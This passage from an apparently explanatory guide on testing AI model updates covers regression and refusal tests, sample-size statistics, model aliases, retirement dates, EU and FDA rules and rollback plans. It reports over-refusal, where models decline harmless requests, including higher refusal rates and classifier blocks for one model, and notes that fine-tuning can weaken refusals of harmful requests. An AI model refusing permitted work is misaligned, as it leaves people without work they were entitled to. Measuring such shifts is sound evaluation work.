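| Unchanged facts | Questions with lasting answers, and dated questions about the past | A right answer has become wrong |
| General skills | Reasoning, following instructions, using long documents | Scores fall on any one skill |
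| Harmful requests | Requests that the model should decline | It declines fewer of them |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | It declines more of them |
| The organisation's own tasks | Real past requests, with personal details removed | Wrong results, broken formats, higher cost or delay |

The organisation should test the whole product, with its usual instructions, search tools and filters, because that is what users get. Repeating the knowledge questions with search turned off is also useful. If the new version can answer them only with search, the product still depends on the search index for those facts.

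The last check needs the most work, since nobody else will do it. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, delay and cost. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, Google is replacing Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 4 Carbon at the same price per token, but Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks. The extra tokens can raise the cost and slow the response, so a program that stops waiting after 30 seconds might start to fail. Organisations should also keep their test questions and results on their own systems. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, which customers used for such tests, to close on November 30, 2026.

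Over-refusal is easy to miss because a refusal may not look like an error. The Amazon Bedrock page for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than for earlier Claude models. When a safety classifier blocks a request, the customer's software receives an ordinary success code and a separate field marks the refusal, so software that checks only for error codes would count the refusal as a success. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to plan for handling refusals, retrying on another Claude model and new billing rules.

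### Comparing answers question by question

An average score can hide many answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as the question-by-question counts for OLMo2-7B showed. If the old and new versions each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, the new one may still fail on 150 that the old one answered correctly, having corrected 150 others.

The organisation should give the old and updated models the same questions and have someone read every answer that changed from right to wrong, because some errors matter far more than others. A pharmacy might accept a few new errors about history but none about a drug's maximum dose.

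Some answers also change by chance, because the software picks tokens partly at random. Running the old version twice on the same questions measures this. If 4% of its answers differ between those two runs, a 5% difference between the old and new versions is mostly noise. The same person or program should grade both versions without knowing which version produced each answer.

### How many prompts a refusal test needs

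Detecting a small fall in the refusal rate takes a large test. Suppose the old version refuses 95% of harmful requests and the organisation wants to know if the new one refuses only 93%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the fall if it is real.

If each version gets its own random set of prompts, the number needed per version is

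$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates. The other two numbers come from the normal distribution: 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,(0.0475+0.0651)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}210$$

Guo and colleagues used 200 harmful requests. With that many prompts per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if it were about 8 points or more.

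Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number, because prompts that both refuse or both answer add no noise to the comparison. Let *r* be the share of prompts that only the old version refuses and *s* the share that only the new version refuses. The fall in the refusal rate is *r* − *s*, and the number of prompts is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,r+s-(r-s)^2\,]}{(r-s)^2}$$

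If *r* is 3% and *s* is 1%, about 780 prompts are enough. The test needs more prompts as more answers change between versions. If the two versions' refusals were unrelated, *r* would be 6.65% and *s* 4.65%, and the formula would again give 2,210.

Here is what such a test might look like with 1,000 prompts:

| | New version refuses | New version complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version refuses** | 920 | 30 |
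| **Old version complies** | 10 | 40 |

The refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 93%. If the update had made no real difference, the 40 changed answers would tend to split evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Comparing just the two totals, as if they came from separate prompts, would give about 6% instead, and someone might conclude that nothing had changed.

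These calculations treat each prompt as independent evidence. Ten rewordings of one request add much less evidence than ten different requests, so the calculations overstate the evidence from a long list of prompts made from a few templates.

Failing to detect a fall doesn't prove that there wasn't one. It is better to set the largest acceptable fall beforehand and release the model only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below it. In this example the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, so with a limit of 3 points the new version would fail, even though the measured fall was 2.

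Running more checks increases the chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing has got worse, six independent checks at the 5% significance level have a 26% chance of producing at least one. A marginal failure is a reason to repeat that check with fresh questions before rejecting the update.

### Fixed versions, moving aliases and retirement dates

Customers can compare two versions of a model only if they know which one they are using. A fixed model name always refers to the same weights, but the provider can switch an alias to a newer model at any time.

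The best-known demonstration of the difference is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model was sold under the same name in both months. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran as working code without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

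The June version of GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran each reply as it stood, so correct code with those marks counted as a failure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out after many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Failures caused by formatting don't show a loss of ability, but they would still have broken the product of a customer whose software ran the replies directly. A release test should therefore record separately whether an answer is correct and whether it has the required format.

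A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias but is a fixed version, whereas Anthropic treated the similar "claude-sonnet-4-5" as an alias for the latest dated version of that model. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" is an alias, which Google moved to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

According to Anthropic, if a fixed version of a model starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is a change to the software around it. A news item in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives. An organisation can catch such changes by running a small set of test questions every day.

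Fixed versions also expire. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list and Google's announcements give these dates:

| Provider | Notice | Dates for particular models | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: November 30, 2026; Claude Opus 4.5: January 22, 2027; Claude Opus 5.5: not before September 22, 2027 | They fail |
| OpenAI | Normally at least six months; possibly two weeks for previews | GPT-5: December 11, 2026; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: January 14, 2027; GPT-5.1: April 1, 2027 | They fail |
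| Google, Gemini API | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro; 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 2.5 Pro: December 1, 2026; Gemini 4 Argon: December 15, 2026 | A different model answers them |

Providers can bring these dates forward at short notice. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum for generally available models. On September 18, Google told customers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated, but by November 2 it had announced the end of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Gemini 4 Argon will have lasted nine weeks from general release. Anthropic's models have usually lasted longer, with most deprecated about a year after release, according to the company's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*.

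Google's automatic redirection keeps a product running, but it can also give users a model that hasn't been tested in that product. Since December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which doesn't accept some of the older model's settings. Failed requests are easy to notice, but changes in the model's answers may not be. Customers should therefore log the model version supplied with each response, where the provider includes one, and set an alert for when it changes.

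The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own schedules for Claude models. Google Cloud also handles requests for retired models differently from the Gemini API. These requests typically return an error on Google Cloud, according to its *Model versions* page.

### When an update changes legal duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Someone else who modifies the model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission asks whether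 the modification took more than a third of the original model's training computation:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If continual pretraining leaves the number of parameters unchanged, compute is proportional to the number of tokens under the $6ND$ approximation, so we can compare token counts instead. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so another organisation could train it on nearly 5 trillion more before reaching the threshold, far more than the 6 billion that Öncel and colleagues used.

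An organisation that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations if the original model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. For other general-purpose models, it is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 700 billion tokens.

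A modifier who becomes a provider must document the changes, publish a summary of the added training data and adopt a copyright policy for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models, including risk assessment. When the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission considers the result the same model, however much training is added. The provider must therefore keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue assessing the risks.

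According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. But Alssum and colleagues found that even a little fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the threshold is a poor guide to safety.

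In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer can include in its marketing application a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on August 18, 2025, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

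The FDA considers whether the authorised plan covers the change, not how much computation the change takes. The table applies both sets of rules to the main kinds of update. The FDA column is an interpretation of the general rule, so a manufacturer should confirm it with the agency.

| Update | EU: does the organisation become the model's provider? | FDA: does the device need a new application? |
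|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining of another company's model | Normally only above one third of the original computation | Not if the plan covers the retraining and the device passes the planned tests |
| Changed document index | No, because the model itself stays the same | Not if the plan covers it; otherwise it depends on the effect on safety and effectiveness |
| Switch to another company's new model | No; the company that supplies the model is normally its provider | Probably, unless the plan specifically covers the replacement |
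| New general-purpose model trained by the organisation | Yes, if it puts the model on the EU market | Probably, for the same reason |

An organisation that builds a product around another provider's model may still have duties under the AI Act for that product. A medical device manufacturer should also use fixed model versions, because otherwise the provider could replace the model before anyone had run the tests in the plan.

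### Preparing a rollback

Some faults appear only in real use, so the organisation needs a way to return to the old version. It should prepare this before the release:

1. **Save the old release as a unit.** Record the model's name, instructions, settings and filters, and keep a dated copy of the document index. Going back to the old model with the new instructions would create a combination that nobody has tested. With an open-weight model, keep the old weights as well.
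2. **Check how long the old version will remain available.** If Anthropic gives 60 days' notice and testing takes six weeks, only 18 days are left in which to go back. Testing should therefore start when a suitable replacement comes out, not when the retirement notice arrives.
3. **Release in stages.** First run the new version on copies of real requests without showing anyone its answers, then give it a small share of users. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one case.
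4. **Decide in advance what will trigger a rollback.** Examples are a rise in refusals of ordinary requests, a certain number of badly formatted answers, or a single dangerous error. Name someone who can order the rollback at any hour, and practise it once.
5. **Have a second fallback.** Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 after its release, as it announced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and restored it later. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, Google's customers reported that a model briefly stopped working before its official end. A tested model from another provider protects against both.
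6. **Keep urgent corrections separate from the model.** The old version will bring back its outdated facts. If a drug warning or a change in the law can't wait, put it in the index or the instructions, and make sure that the rollback doesn't remove it.
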